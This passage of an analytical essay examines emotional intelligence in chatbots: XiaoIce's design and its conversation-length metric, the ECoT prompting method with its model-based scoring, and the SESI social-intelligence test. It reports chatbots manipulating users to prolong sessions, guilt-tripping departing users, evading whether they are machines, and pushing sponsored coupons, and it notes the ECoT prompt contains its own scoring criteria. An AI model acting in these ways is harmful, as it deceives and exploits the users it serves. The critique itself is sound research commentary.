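| Empathy | Empathy: identify the user's emotions, follow how they change, understand what the user needs |
| Social skills | Social skills: fit replies to the user, encourage, joke, steer the conversation |
| None | Personality: a consistent age, gender, manner of speaking and outlook |
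| None | Integration with IQ: answer questions and complete tasks in an emotionally suitable way |

XiaoIce's designers kept the two of Goleman's domains that concern other people, empathy and social skills, and dropped the three that concern oneself. They treat motivation only as something the chatbot should give its user. The paper lists "self-management" as a skill, but there it means simulating moods and remembering past events, whereas Goleman used the term for handling a mood one already has.

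The engineers gave XiaoIce a personality in place of the missing domains, although Goleman had insisted that a warm, outgoing nature is not a competency. Its persona in China was an 18-year-old girl who was always reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny, and so had no bad moods to control. The engineers chose this persona by analysing the conversations of millions of people and marking as "desired" those who did not swear, bully or make inappropriate requests. Most of the people they marked were young women.

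XiaoIce's makers give an odd example of combining EQ with IQ. When a user asks the time, XiaoIce has the answer but replies with something else to draw the user out. It gives the time only at the end, then asks whether the user is planning a trip. Most people who ask a friend the time would find this irritating.

### How XiaoIce chose a reply

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a conversation to illustrate how the chatbot works. A man writes that he is nervous because his company wants him to be lead singer in a competition. XiaoIce praises him and mentions that its own idol, Ashin of the band Mayday, is a lead singer too. The man loses interest. XiaoIce gives him a virtual hug and advises him to sleep well, and he says he is going to bed. XiaoIce replies that it will see its idol in its dreams. The man then asks,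 "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

The program handles this message in six steps:

1. The dialogue manager, which controls the conversation, adds the message to a working memory. The memory starts empty in each session and stores what both sides have written, with the names and emotions that the program has detected.
2. The empathetic computing module rewrites the message, if necessary, so that it makes sense on its own. This one needs no change. When the man next writes that he neither likes nor dislikes "him", the module substitutes "Ashin".
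3. The module fills in a description of the user. It records the topic (music, Ashin), his intent (a request), his emotion (sad and nervous earlier, now neutral) and his opinion of the topic (neutral). His stored profile adds that he is 25, a salesman, quiet and serious, and interested in singing.
4. Using a set of rules of thumb, the module fills in a matching description of the reply it wants. The reply should stay on Ashin, give information, and sound happy and positive. It should also suit an 18-year-old girl who likes music.
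5. The dialogue manager chooses a skill. Ordinary text goes to general conversation, a photograph to a skill that comments on pictures, and a very unhappy message to a comforting skill. By 2018 XiaoIce had 230 skills.
6. The chosen skill picks the words. General conversation collects up to 400 replies from a database of past conversations, up to 20 that a neural network has just written, and up to 400 sentences from sources such as lectures and news articles. A ranking program scores them for how well they fit the message, the conversation so far and the description from step 4, and the skill picks at random among the high scorers.

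The reply is "Why not? You don't like him?"

The two descriptions also guide the neural network as it writes. The program turns them into lists of numbers, e_Q for the user and e_R for the reply, and combines them as v = σ(W_Q e_Q + W_R e_R). The weights W come from training, and σ converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. The network receives v at every word, so the user's mood and XiaoIce's persona influence the whole sentence. However, about 70 percent of replies came from XiaoIce's own earlier conversations rather than from the network.

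Another part of the dialogue manager decides when to change the subject. It looks for signs such as bland answers from the user ("OK", "I see") or a reply from XiaoIce that merely repeats the user's words. It then ranks new topics by relevance, freshness, popularity, the user's interests, and how often other users have taken them up. In this conversation XiaoIce moves on to one of Ashin's songs and plays it, and the man is touched. XiaoIce then offers to tell him when concert tickets go on sale.

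This is impressive engineering for 2018, but the empathy is less consistent because the conversation never returns to the singing competition that made him nervous.

### The target: conversation turns per session

The engineers judged their changes mainly by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the total number of turns divided by the number of sessions. In their examples, one turn is a user's message and XiaoIce's reply. Three sessions of 4, 10 and 55 turns would give a CPS of 23, the average XiaoIce reached.

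Shum and colleagues set different target conversation lengths for different systems: one turn for a search engine, one to three for a personal assistant, three to seven for a program that books travel, and at least ten for a social chatbot. A long conversation is therefore a sign of failure for most software. Zhou and colleagues put human conversations at 9 turns, based on their own user study, and conversations with Amazon's latest experimental chatbots at 14.6.

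| Version | Launched | CPS | Users | Some of the main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Replies retrieved from a database |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | More chat platforms |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images and voice |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Specialised chat about music and films |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Replies written by a neural network, spoken conversation |
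| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | New empathy models |

XiaoIce's makers count subscribed users as active users, so their figure of 660 million does not show how many people were still chatting. Shum and colleagues, writing about three years after the launch, counted only "more than 100 million unique users".

Such averages are also sensitive to extreme cases. XiaoIce's longest session in China ran to 7,151 turns over 29 and a half hours, or one exchange every 15 seconds. The makers checked that the user was not another bot. Adding that session to 500 ordinary ones of 9 turns each would raise the average from 9 to 23. Sessions this long must be very rare, but a median would have better represented the typical conversation.

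Zhou and colleagues thought CPS was hard to game because they averaged it over one to six months. A chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people will come back to it. A skill that answers a weather question quickly shortens that session but may make the user trust the chatbot enough to return.

This works only if the engineers also track the number of users, as they did, because CPS can rise when people leave. Suppose a chatbot has 100 casual users who average 5 turns a session and 100 devoted users who average 41, and everyone has one session a day. The CPS is 23. If half the casual users quit in annoyance, it rises to 29.

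Together, the two measures guard only against a boring chatbot. They don't guard against dependence, because a user who comes to depend on XiaoIce talks longer and keeps coming back, which improves both measures.

### Does a long conversation show emotional intelligence?

XiaoIce's makers argue that people don't spend time with a companion who doesn't understand them. The argument has some merit. Users told Microsoft that they felt supported and had a more positive outlook after talking to XiaoIce, and the program used its comforting skill in more than 50 million sessions in which it had detected very negative feelings. People who hated the sympathy would presumably have stopped talking to it.

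But CPS has poor construct validity as a measure of emotional intelligence, since people also talk for a long time because they are bored, lonely or unable to sleep. The makers' own experiments point the same way. They tested new components by giving them to some users and comparing results:

- The component that changes the subject raised the CPS of general conversation by 0.5.
- Adding the neural network and the database of lecture and news sentences also raised it by 0.5.
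- Commenting on pictures doubled CPS in conversations that contained pictures.
- The empathetic computing module, which the makers say "reflects XiaoIce's EQ", produced no significant change.

CPS had already reached 23 two years before the new empathy models arrived. XiaoIce's makers point to its users on Weibo, a Chinese social network, who grew from 0.5 million to 5.1 million during the empathy module's three-month test. They also argue that the module kept CPS at 23 while new task skills were pulling it down. Either claim may be true, but growth over three months can have many causes, and the makers give no figure for users without the module. CPS is also a doubtful measure of emotional intelligence, since XiaoIce's was two and a half times a human's and did not rise when the module was added.

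XiaoIce's makers built engagement into their definition of empathy when they trained its ranking program. People labelled possible replies 0 if they were likely to end the conversation, 1 if they were likely to keep it going, and 2 if they were empathetic and likely to drive it forward. A helpful reply that was likely to end the conversation therefore could not get a 2. For a user with a stomach ache, asking whether he had been drinking hot water, a common Chinese home remedy, earned a 1, while inviting him to talk to XiaoIce as a distraction earned a 2. For comments on pictures, the program set the labels automatically from how often users responded.

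The makers' showcase of "Chat with EQ" has the same problem. A woman writes after midnight that she is exhausted from waiting for a late train, and says good night. XiaoIce replies, "But I am not sleepy yet." The conversation continues for another half hour, reaching 34 turns in all, and she tries to say good night again. Parts of it are good. When she claims not to care about a man she has loved in secret, XiaoIce suggests that maybe she does. Goleman thinks emotional intelligence sometimes requires this sort of uncomfortable truth. She ends in a better mood, though a considerate friend might have let her sleep.

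The nervous singer had also said he was taking XiaoIce's advice and going to bed. Zhou and colleagues explain that the program introduced the song because it detected that he was about to end the conversation.

Other companies have since gone much further. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. The apps made users feel guilty, hinted at what they would miss, or described physically holding them back. These tactics significantly increased engagement. They also require some skill with emotions, since making someone feel guilty depends on predicting how that person will react.

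XiaoIce's makers left out the parts of Goleman's framework that address this problem. A chatbot has no impulses to regulate, but it does choose replies by score, so the equivalent of self-control would be a rule that sometimes stops it from choosing the highest-scoring reply. Goleman also required people with influence to put collective goals ahead of their own. When a user of Rinna, the Japanese version, wrote that he was hungry, Rinna suggested cookies, named its favourite kind, and told him how to ask for a coupon from a grocery chain. Shum and colleagues describe this as waiting until the user's intention was clear, though Rinna had brought up the cookies. The coupons sold far better than those from other channels.

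### The makers' own worries

Zhou and colleagues warned that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality is impossible to find in real people, so users might form unrealistic expectations and become addicted. They wrote that the system may step in, rather than leave a user in control, if she is harming herself by cutting off everyone except XiaoIce.

"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" describes several safeguards. Each session ends after 30 minutes to force people to take a break. If someone starts a long activity at two in the morning, XiaoIce can suggest going to bed instead. Some skills work only in groups, because the makers wanted XiaoIce to help people connect with one another, not replace human company. The paper also states that users should never be confused about whether they are talking to a machine.

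The makers' sample conversations do not always meet these standards. In a first session, a user asks XiaoIce whether it is human, and it replies, "Well, you'll know it after chatting with me more." When he asks whether it is a chatbot, it answers, "So what?" The makers present the same user's next two months as a success. By the end, he talks to XiaoIce almost every day, and it is his "preferred choice" whenever he needs someone to talk to. The makers give no evidence on whether users of the group skills made more friends, or whether people who reached the 30-minute limit started again.

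### What the trials found

Researchers have since run controlled trials on newer chatbots than XiaoIce. In the largest, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the questionnaires, which measured loneliness on a scale of 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use on scales of 1 to 5.

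People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways, and they socialised less with other people. This held for every kind of voice and conversation. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent.

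The researchers did not control how long people chatted, so the link with heavy use is a correlation. Lonely people may simply chat more. Either way, a company that measures success by long sessions counts many people who are doing badly as successes.

Shorter, fixed periods of chatbot use look less harmful. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games every day for three weeks. Overall, the chatbot did not significantly change their social health or relationships. In a follow-up four weeks later, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. With only 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed a small effect or harm to a vulnerable minority. People who volunteer to be assigned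 a chatbot may also differ from those who seek one out on their own.

Other studies suggest that relief and dependence can occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reviews research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness and more problematic use than others. It also cites a study of Replika users who reported intense feelings of loss when the company changed how their companion behaved.

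### Rules in China and California

China now directly regulates this kind of product under interim measures that five government agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and that took effect on 15 July. Article 2, translated by the law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The XiaoIce of 2018 would fit that description closely. The rules list emotional dependence as a risk, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures against addiction and protections for children and older people.

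An earlier draft would have required companies to remind people that they were talking to a machine when users showed signs of excessive reliance, and again after two hours of continuous use, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*.

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), the state's first law on companion chatbots, defines them by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer-service bots and most voice assistants. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is not one, so XiaoIce's evasive answer would no longer be enough. The company must also have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at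 least every three hours, a much weaker limit than the one XiaoIce's makers chose. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not restrict what a company may optimise its chatbot for.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law on 10 September 2026, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

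The 2025 law's break reminders apply only to users a company knows to be minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that under the new law, a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

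## Emotional Chain-of-Thought, a prompt based on Goleman's five elements

Microsoft's engineers spent years building XiaoIce's emotional manner. With a general-purpose language model, a researcher can try for a similar effect by writing a page of instructions as a **prompt**, the text a person gives the model to work from. *Enhancing Emotional Generation Capability of Large Language Models via Emotional Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) presents one such prompt, Emotional Chain-of-Thought (ECoT), based on Goleman's list of emotional skills.

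Chain-of-thought, a technique from 2022, helps language models solve more mathematics and reasoning problems by having them write out intermediate steps before answering. Li's team thought that a good emotional reply also takes several steps, and that models skip them. In their opening example, a model that has to reply with humour makes a contemptuous joke about the user's coworker.

### From five elements to five steps

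Li and colleagues credit the 1995 book, but they use the names Goleman adopted for the five elements in 1998. They rewrote each element in terms of sentiment analysis, the branch of computing that sorts text by the feelings it expresses. They then merged two of the elements and turned each of the remaining four into an instruction.

| Goleman's element | Rewritten as | After merging | Instruction in the prompt |
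|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Recognising others' emotions | Recognising others' emotions | Step 2: identify the listener's emotions and explain them |
| Self-awareness | Recognising self-emotions | Recognising self-emotions | Step 3: identify the speaker's emotions and explain them |
| Self-regulation | Controlling negative self-emotions | Managing self-emotions | Step 4: as the speaker, think how to reply with empathy |
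| Motivation | Activating positive self-emotions | Managing self-emotions | Step 4, as above |
| Social skills | Influencing others' emotions | Influencing others' emotions | Step 5: consider how the reply will affect the listener |

Step 1, describing the conversation, has no counterpart in Goleman.

The prompt leaves out much of the content of Goleman's elements. Li and colleagues' summary of social skills includes persuasion, settling disputes and leading people, but the prompt keeps only the effect on the listener's feelings. Motivation, which for Goleman is mostly about achievement and commitment, is reduced to having positive feelings. Their summary of empathy includes behaving openly and honestly, yet neither the steps nor the guidelines for replying mention honesty.

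The biggest change is in the meaning of "self". The model receives a conversation between a speaker and a listener and has to write the speaker's next line, so the "self-emotions" are those of a character whose earlier lines somebody else wrote or acted. A person who notices that her face has gone hot can learn something about herself that others may not see. In Step 3, the model instead infers a person's feelings from a transcript, as it did in Step 2. XiaoIce's designers left self-awareness out of their requirements, whereas Li and colleagues kept the label but used it for a second exercise in empathy. They dropped the step when they used ECoT to write news headlines and picture captions, where the model has no character to play.

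Step 4 has a similar problem. Its title is "Managing Self-Emotions", but the model only has to think about how to reply with empathy. No instruction covers how the character should manage an emotion such as fury.

The full prompt also contains guidelines for a good reply, permission to use emoji and a limit of 30 words. Li and colleagues summarise the method as

P, R = LLM_θ(Q, C, E, G, T)

In Emotional Chain-of-Thought, a language model with trained parameters θ receives a task Q, a context C, a required emotion E (empathy or humour), guidelines G and thinking steps T. It produces its written thinking P and a reply R. Many prompts include worked examples, but Li and colleagues chose guidelines instead. Unlike a sum, which has one answer, a message from a sad friend could have many good replies, and a reply that suits one conversation may be wrong for the next.

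### The Emotional Generation Score

The lack of a single right answer also makes replies hard to mark. Li and colleagues' solution was the Emotional Generation Score (EGS), in which another language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, does the marking. It receives the conversation along with several candidate replies and gives each reply 1 to 10 points on four criteria:

- The reply is relevant to the context.
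- It does not imply negative emotions toward anyone or anything.
- It reflects positive emotions, such as happiness, empathy, support or comfort.
- It has a positive effect on the conversation, for example by easing bad feelings on both sides.

The total runs from 4 to 40. GPT-3.5 does not see the model's written thinking.

Li and colleagues describe the score as incorporating Goleman's theory "as a consensus of human experts". Psychologists have disputed the theory since the 1990s, so this description is hard to accept. The score is also only loosely linked to the theory. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing the Emotional Generation Capability of Large Language Models via Emotional Chain-of-Thought* (2024), based the score on five dimensions close to Goleman's, including self-management and self-motivation. In the final version, the score has one criterion for relevance and three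 for positivity. None of the four assesses whether the reply shows an understanding of what the listener feels and why, which is the point of Step 2.

### The results

Li and colleagues tested ECoT on 2,151 samples: 1,351 conversations from four datasets, 400 news articles and 400 pictures. The table gives results for two models from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, on two of the conversation datasets. IEMOCAP contains dialogues performed by actors, many of them quarrels, and ESConv contains chats in which one person tries to support another through a difficulty.

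| Source of the reply | IEMOCAP | ESConv |
|---|---|---|
| The person in the original dialogue | 25.13 | 30.32 |
| Llama 2 | 27.13 | 24.47 |
| Llama 2 with ECoT | 32.42 | 36.52 |
| GPT-4 | 31.62 | 33.48 |
| GPT-4 with the guidelines only | 32.43 | 36.06 |
| GPT-4 with the steps only | 35.98 | 34.77 |
| GPT-4 with ECoT | 36.02 | 36.70 |

Every model tested improved on every dataset. The largest gain was Llama 2's 12 points on ESConv, which brought this small model almost level with GPT-4, after trailing it by 9 points. The prompt may have supplied what Llama 2 lacked, or the score may not distinguish well between good and excellent replies.

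The part of the prompt that helps most depends on the dataset. On ESConv, the guidelines alone produced four fifths of GPT-4's gain. On IEMOCAP, they had almost no effect, and the steps alone produced nearly all of the gain, plausibly because the model tends to keep playing its angry character in a quarrel until the steps direct its attention to the other person. On news headlines, the steps alone scored slightly higher than the full prompt.

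### The prompt contains part of the marking scheme

Three of the scoring criteria overlap with the guidelines or steps. The second repeats the guideline that a reply "should not imply negative emotions toward anyone or anything", adding only the word "speaker's", and gives the same four examples in the same order (disgust, resentment, discrimination and hatred). The third lists encouragement, comfort and support among its positive emotions, and the guidelines call for all three. The fourth is close to Step 5.

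The main comparison is between GPT-4 with ECoT, which is given the scoring criteria in its prompt, and GPT-4 without ECoT, which is not, so the higher score with ECoT is weak evidence of greater emotional intelligence. Stating a goal in a prompt is legitimate, but the gain then shows mainly that the model follows instructions.

The steps-only run partly answers this objection, because it leaves out the copied sentence and still raises the score. However, the steps include replying with empathy and not hurting the listener's feelings, which also earn marks. None of the researchers' tables compares ECoT with a plain instruction to think step by step, which they would have needed to find out whether Goleman's elements contribute anything. They did compare their steps with ones the models wrote for themselves, and found that weaker models such as Llama 2 wrote poor ones. This shows that a small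 model benefits from carefully written steps, but not that the steps have to come from Goleman.

### Three raters and an automatic score

Li and colleagues checked EGS against human judgements. They took 50 samples from each of four datasets, including DailyDialog (everyday conversations), PENS (news articles) and COCO (pictures), and generated replies with GPT-4 and ECoT. Three volunteers with master's degrees in psychology then marked the replies on the same criteria as GPT-3.5.

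| Dataset | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 30.56 | 33.44 | 31.20 | 36.32 |
| IEMOCAP | 34.08 | 34.44 | 29.92 | 31.68 |
| PENS | 28.64 | 30.08 | 30.56 | 31.28 |
| COCO | 27.36 | 31.84 | 32.32 | 33.64 |

They concluded that EGS is close to human marking and can replace it. But on three of the four datasets, GPT-3.5 gave higher scores than every human rater. On DailyDialog, it exceeded the raters' average by 4.6 points, nearly twice the 2.4 points that ECoT had added to GPT-4's score there.

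Averages are also the wrong thing to compare. Suppose the raters give one reply 38 and another 22, while GPT-3.5 gives the first 22 and the second 38. Both averages are 30, but the raters and GPT-3.5 disagree about which reply is better. A useful check would compare the marks reply by reply, but Li and colleagues report only the averages.

A more basic gap is that the raters marked only replies written with ECoT, so the check offers no evidence that people prefer these replies to GPT-4's ordinary ones. Li and colleagues had already used a method that could have shown whether they do. Before designing the prompt, they had three volunteers accept or reject replies by four models to 151 IEMOCAP dialogues. The volunteers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of about .60 to .65 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The acceptance rates showed that models without guidance often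 did badly. The researchers report no such test for replies written with ECoT.

GPT-4 with ECoT scored 31.68 on 50 IEMOCAP dialogues but 36.02 on all 151, which is puzzling because the other 101 replies would have to average about 38 out of 40. One possible cause is that GPT-3.5 marks several replies side by side, so a reply's mark may depend on the replies it is compared with. The 4.3-point difference between the two scores is nearly as large as the 4.4-point gain from ECoT on this dataset.

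### Can a language model judge emotional replies?

Researchers have since tested models as judges more carefully, with fairly encouraging results. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), language models matched experts well on the aspects of empathy where the experts agreed with each other, and did much better than crowd workers. Experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about subjective qualities. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares two model judges with clinically trained raters on three aspects of emotional support, including soothing. The judges' agreement with the raters was between .63 and .72, again measured by kappa.

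Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had four models from different companies judge 74 real ESConv conversations. The models' scores correlated with one another at .62 to .85, but their combined scores correlated with the participants' ratings at only about .40, or .15 on a statistic that handles tied ratings better. Huang and colleagues put agreement between human raters at only about .45 for judgements of this kind, so the low correlation doesn't prove the models wrong. Still, agreement among models is a poor substitute for the opinion of the person who needed support.

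Using a model as a judge can therefore be reasonable if its criteria describe visible behaviour and someone has compared its scores with experts' scores for each reply. EGS meets neither condition well. Its criterion of "a positive effect on the conversation", for example, requires the judge to guess what happens next.

### The angry customer

One of Li and colleagues' examples from IEMOCAP shows what their criteria favour. A man phones his provider, swears at what he takes for a machine and demands an operator. He apologises to the agent and says he has had no incoming calls for about three days. The agent says a satellite is down, tells him to be patient because everybody is busy, and eventually advises him to write down his problems and fax them in. In the original dialogue he answers, "Oh, my God."

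GPT-4 with ECoT has to write the customer's line instead. At Step 2 it describes the agent as patient, professional and possibly stressed. At Step 3 it correctly describes the customer as intensely frustrated, angry and desperate. At Step 4 it proposes that he acknowledge the agent's efforts, and at Step 5 it expects this to encourage the agent. The customer then thanks the agent and says that "your professionalism isn't going unnoticed in a tough situation". He no longer mentions the phone. This would probably sound sarcastic, since he has just been told to fax in his complaints.

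The reply is excellent by these criteria because it shows no resentment, expresses plenty of appreciation and offers the agent some relief. Suppose he had instead said, "I've missed three days of calls and I'm angry. I know you didn't break the satellite, but I'm not faxing you a list. When will it work?" That reply is at least as relevant, but it would lose marks for implying a negative emotion and containing little that is positive.

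Goleman would prefer the angry version, since for him managing feelings means expressing them well, not being nice. In it, the customer says what he feels, doesn't blame the wrong person and asks for what he needs. A Royal Australian Air Force summary of a later Goleman article includes the same idea, that self-awareness and self-management help people control their anxiety about a difficult conversation so that they can have it.

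The criteria make more sense for a chatbot that speaks for itself, since it has no grievance of its own and a lonely user gains nothing from its resentment. They cause problems when the model speaks for a person. Li and colleagues propose an assistant inside WhatsApp or WeChat that suggests replies and excludes anything that might hurt either party's feelings. Such an assistant would have stopped Ruth from telling Owen that it was unfair to accuse her in front of their boss.

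The prompt allows the speaker to disagree, provided that this doesn't hurt the listener, but in practice GPT-4 tends to avoid disagreeing. When a man says that he will buy a new car, although it costs more than replacing his ruined engine, GPT-4's output includes a plan to validate the decision "without explicitly agreeing or disagreeing". Similarly, the criteria for headlines reward positive emotion, and "Home In North Highlands Damaged By Fire" becomes a headline about quick-acting fire crews and a resident who escaped unharmed. Both headlines are accurate, but the new one omits that the fire damaged someone's home.

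### What later researchers did with the method

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models*, added the human comparison that Li's team left out. They ran a simplified version of ECoT on newer models and had four people rate the replies to emotional conversations, including some from ESConv. Average satisfaction rose from 3.50 to 3.53 for GPT-4o, from 3.00 to 3.03 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and from 2.60 to 2.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. These gains are small compared with Llama 2's 12 points out of 40. Having the models refine their own replies worked as well or slightly better, scoring 3.60, 3.03 and 2.84 respectively. Gu and colleagues were promoting a rival prompt, so they had no reason to optimize ECoT, but they had no reason to favor the refining method either.

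Other researchers kept the idea of reasoning about emotion but replaced Goleman's framework. Belay, Ameer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models*, object that ECoT needs handcrafted steps for each task. They built prompts from two theories of how emotions arise. In Schachter and Singer's theory, a person feels bodily arousal and then interprets it. In the other, a person first judges what an event means for them and whether they can cope. When detecting stress in text, Google's Gemma 3 model reached an F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, of 76.5 percent with the prompt based on Schachter and Singer's theory, compared with 63.1 percent with ordinary chain-of-thought.

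These theories suit a chain of reasoning better than Goleman's list of what capable people are good at, because they describe how one thing leads to another. Belay and colleagues also scored answers against existing labels, which is easier to do fairly than scoring a comforting reply. But recognising stress is only the first step in what Li's team wanted.

A second group of papers moved the steps from the prompt into training. *Empathy-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to analyse a person's problem in four layers before replying. Its replies overlapped slightly more with the wording of the reference replies than those of an identical model trained without the layers (.314 against .296), but word overlap is a poor measure of kindness. *CARE* (2025) describes a four-part reasoning chain that its developers added to the ESConv conversations and then reinforced with rewards. *From Emotion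 Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026), which cites ECoT as showing that structured emotional explanations help, describes training on invented therapy-style conversations. Goleman's name now appears mainly in citations, as in *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), which describes ECoT as prompting inspired by his theory.

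### Models that already reason before answering

ECoT was introduced when most models answered immediately unless the prompt gave them steps to follow. Many current models write out long reasoning by default. Nobody seems to have published a test of ECoT on such a model, so the best available evidence comes from comparing models with their reasoning, or "thinking", turned on and off.

Thinking helps somewhat with reading emotions. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social understanding in persuasion scenarios, it raised the accuracy of the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on emotions from 41.0 to 48.75 percent. It did not clearly improve judgments of people's intentions or predictions of their behaviour, and sometimes made them worse.

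Thinking has almost no effect on how well models reply. Huang and colleagues compared 11 models with thinking on and off, and scored how well each held back advice when a user wanted to be heard. Three models improved significantly and none got significantly worse, but the average change was 0.17 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants make good spiritual company, includes the same comparison for three models, and no score moved by more than 0.05. Its developers attribute this to the models failing to recognise what kind of help the person needed, so that longer reasoning led to the same advice. Thinking can make a difference after training. *RLVER* (2025) trained models with emotion-based rewards, and the thinking version gained mainly in insight and depth of empathy, while the other version gained mainly in practical suggestions.

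In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), a plain step-by-step prompt produced only marginal gains for reasoning models, and worked examples worsened their performance, which supports Li and colleagues' decision not to use examples. Li and colleagues' comparison would also be hard to repeat now. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that users can no longer turn off reasoning in flagship models, so there is no clean "without steps" condition to compare with.

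ECoT's guidelines may have stayed useful longer than its steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 was unusually quick to give advice. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to its prompt to reflect and validate, and not to advise unless asked, its score for restraint rose by 3.46 points out of ten, though the gain was only about half as large with judges from two other companies. GPT-4.1, which already tended to listen, hardly changed. As in ECoT, the instruction describes the behaviour that the judges were scoring. That isn't a problem here, because Huang and colleagues were testing whether GPT-5 could still hold back when told to, and it could.

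Li and colleagues scored only the replies, but showing users the written steps may also make a chatbot seem more empathetic. In the *Watching AI Think* (2026) experiment, people who saw emotionally supportive "thinking" before a chatbot's answer gave the chatbot an average empathy score of 55.6, compared with 45.8 from people who saw no thinking.

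## SESI, a social intelligence test for language models

Li's team turned one of Goleman's lists into instructions for a model, and Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) used another to test models in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*. Their Situational Evaluation of Social Intelligence (SESI) gives a model a short account of someone's personal problem and four comments on it, and asks it to pick the best one. The list comes mainly from Goleman's 2006 book, *Social Intelligence*. Xu and Lin's team also drew on a rival book from the same year by the management consultant Karl Albrecht, whose S.P.A.C.E. scheme stands for situational awareness, presence, authenticity, clarity and empathy.

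### Five abilities out of eight

| Goleman's component (2006) | Ability in SESI | What the questions are about |
|---|---|---|
| Primal empathy | None | |
| Attunement | None | |
| Empathic accuracy | Empathy | Why the person feels or acts this way |
| Social cognition | Social cognition | Whether it is normal to act this way |
| Synchrony | None | |
| Self-presentation | Self-presentation | How to get the person's intentions across |
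| Influence | Influence | How to bring about what the person wants |
| Concern | Concern | How to help the person |

SESI has one ability called empathy, where Goleman had three: primal empathy, attunement and empathic accuracy. SESI defines empathy as explicitly understanding and inferring what others think, feel and intend, which matches only empathic accuracy. It leaves out primal empathy and synchrony because they are wordless, and attunement because it means listening with full attention.

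The omissions make sense for a written test, since a typed summary has no tone of voice or posture. But the 2006 book is about people interacting, and a model taking SESI only comments on relationships it has no part in. SESI also leaves caring out of concern, defining it only as identifying what someone needs and choosing a suitable action.

### From a Reddit post to a question

Xu and colleagues made the questions in five steps:

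1. They downloaded the 1,000 most popular posts of 2023 from Reddit's Relationships forum, where 3.4 million members ask for and give advice. They dropped posts with several updates or links to other sites.
2. GPT-3.5 condensed each post into a three-sentence situation and a question.
3. GPT-3.5 then wrote the right answer, in one sentence, from the five replies that forum members had endorsed most. This is a form of consensus scoring.
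4. Some wrong answers are right answers to a different question about the same situation. GPT-3.5 wrote the others by reversing the position of the right answer while keeping it reasonable.
5. Experts removed questions that had no right answer, had more than one, or tested the wrong ability.

This left 100 questions for each ability, or 500 in all. One situation concerns a roommate's boyfriend who has stayed in the poster's apartment for over a month, is rude and goes through the poster's belongings. The influence question is how the poster can deal with him. The right answer is to check the lease for rules on guests, involve the landlord if needed, and consider asking for a lock on the bedroom door. One wrong answer is that the poster may feel frustrated and violated and should address the behaviour. A reversed answer might be to put up with him for the sake of the friendship.

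The answer about feeling violated is true, but it counts as wrong only because it answers the empathy question about the same situation, so rejecting it takes careful reading more than social insight.

SESI has the advantage of using problems that people actually had, half of which involve three or more active characters. Researchers can also make new questions from new posts when models have seen the old ones in training. But the forum's members voted after reading the whole post, while the model reads a summary that averages 44 words. The members also heard only one side of the story and didn't have to live with the consequences of their advice, which may make them more willing than a friend would be to recommend taking a firm line.

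Forum posts also show a relationship only as one person describes it afterwards. *SI-Bench* (2025) describes a test built instead from private conversations on a Chinese social network. The test uses moments when one person had said something challenging or ambiguous and a poor reply could end the conversation.

### The scores

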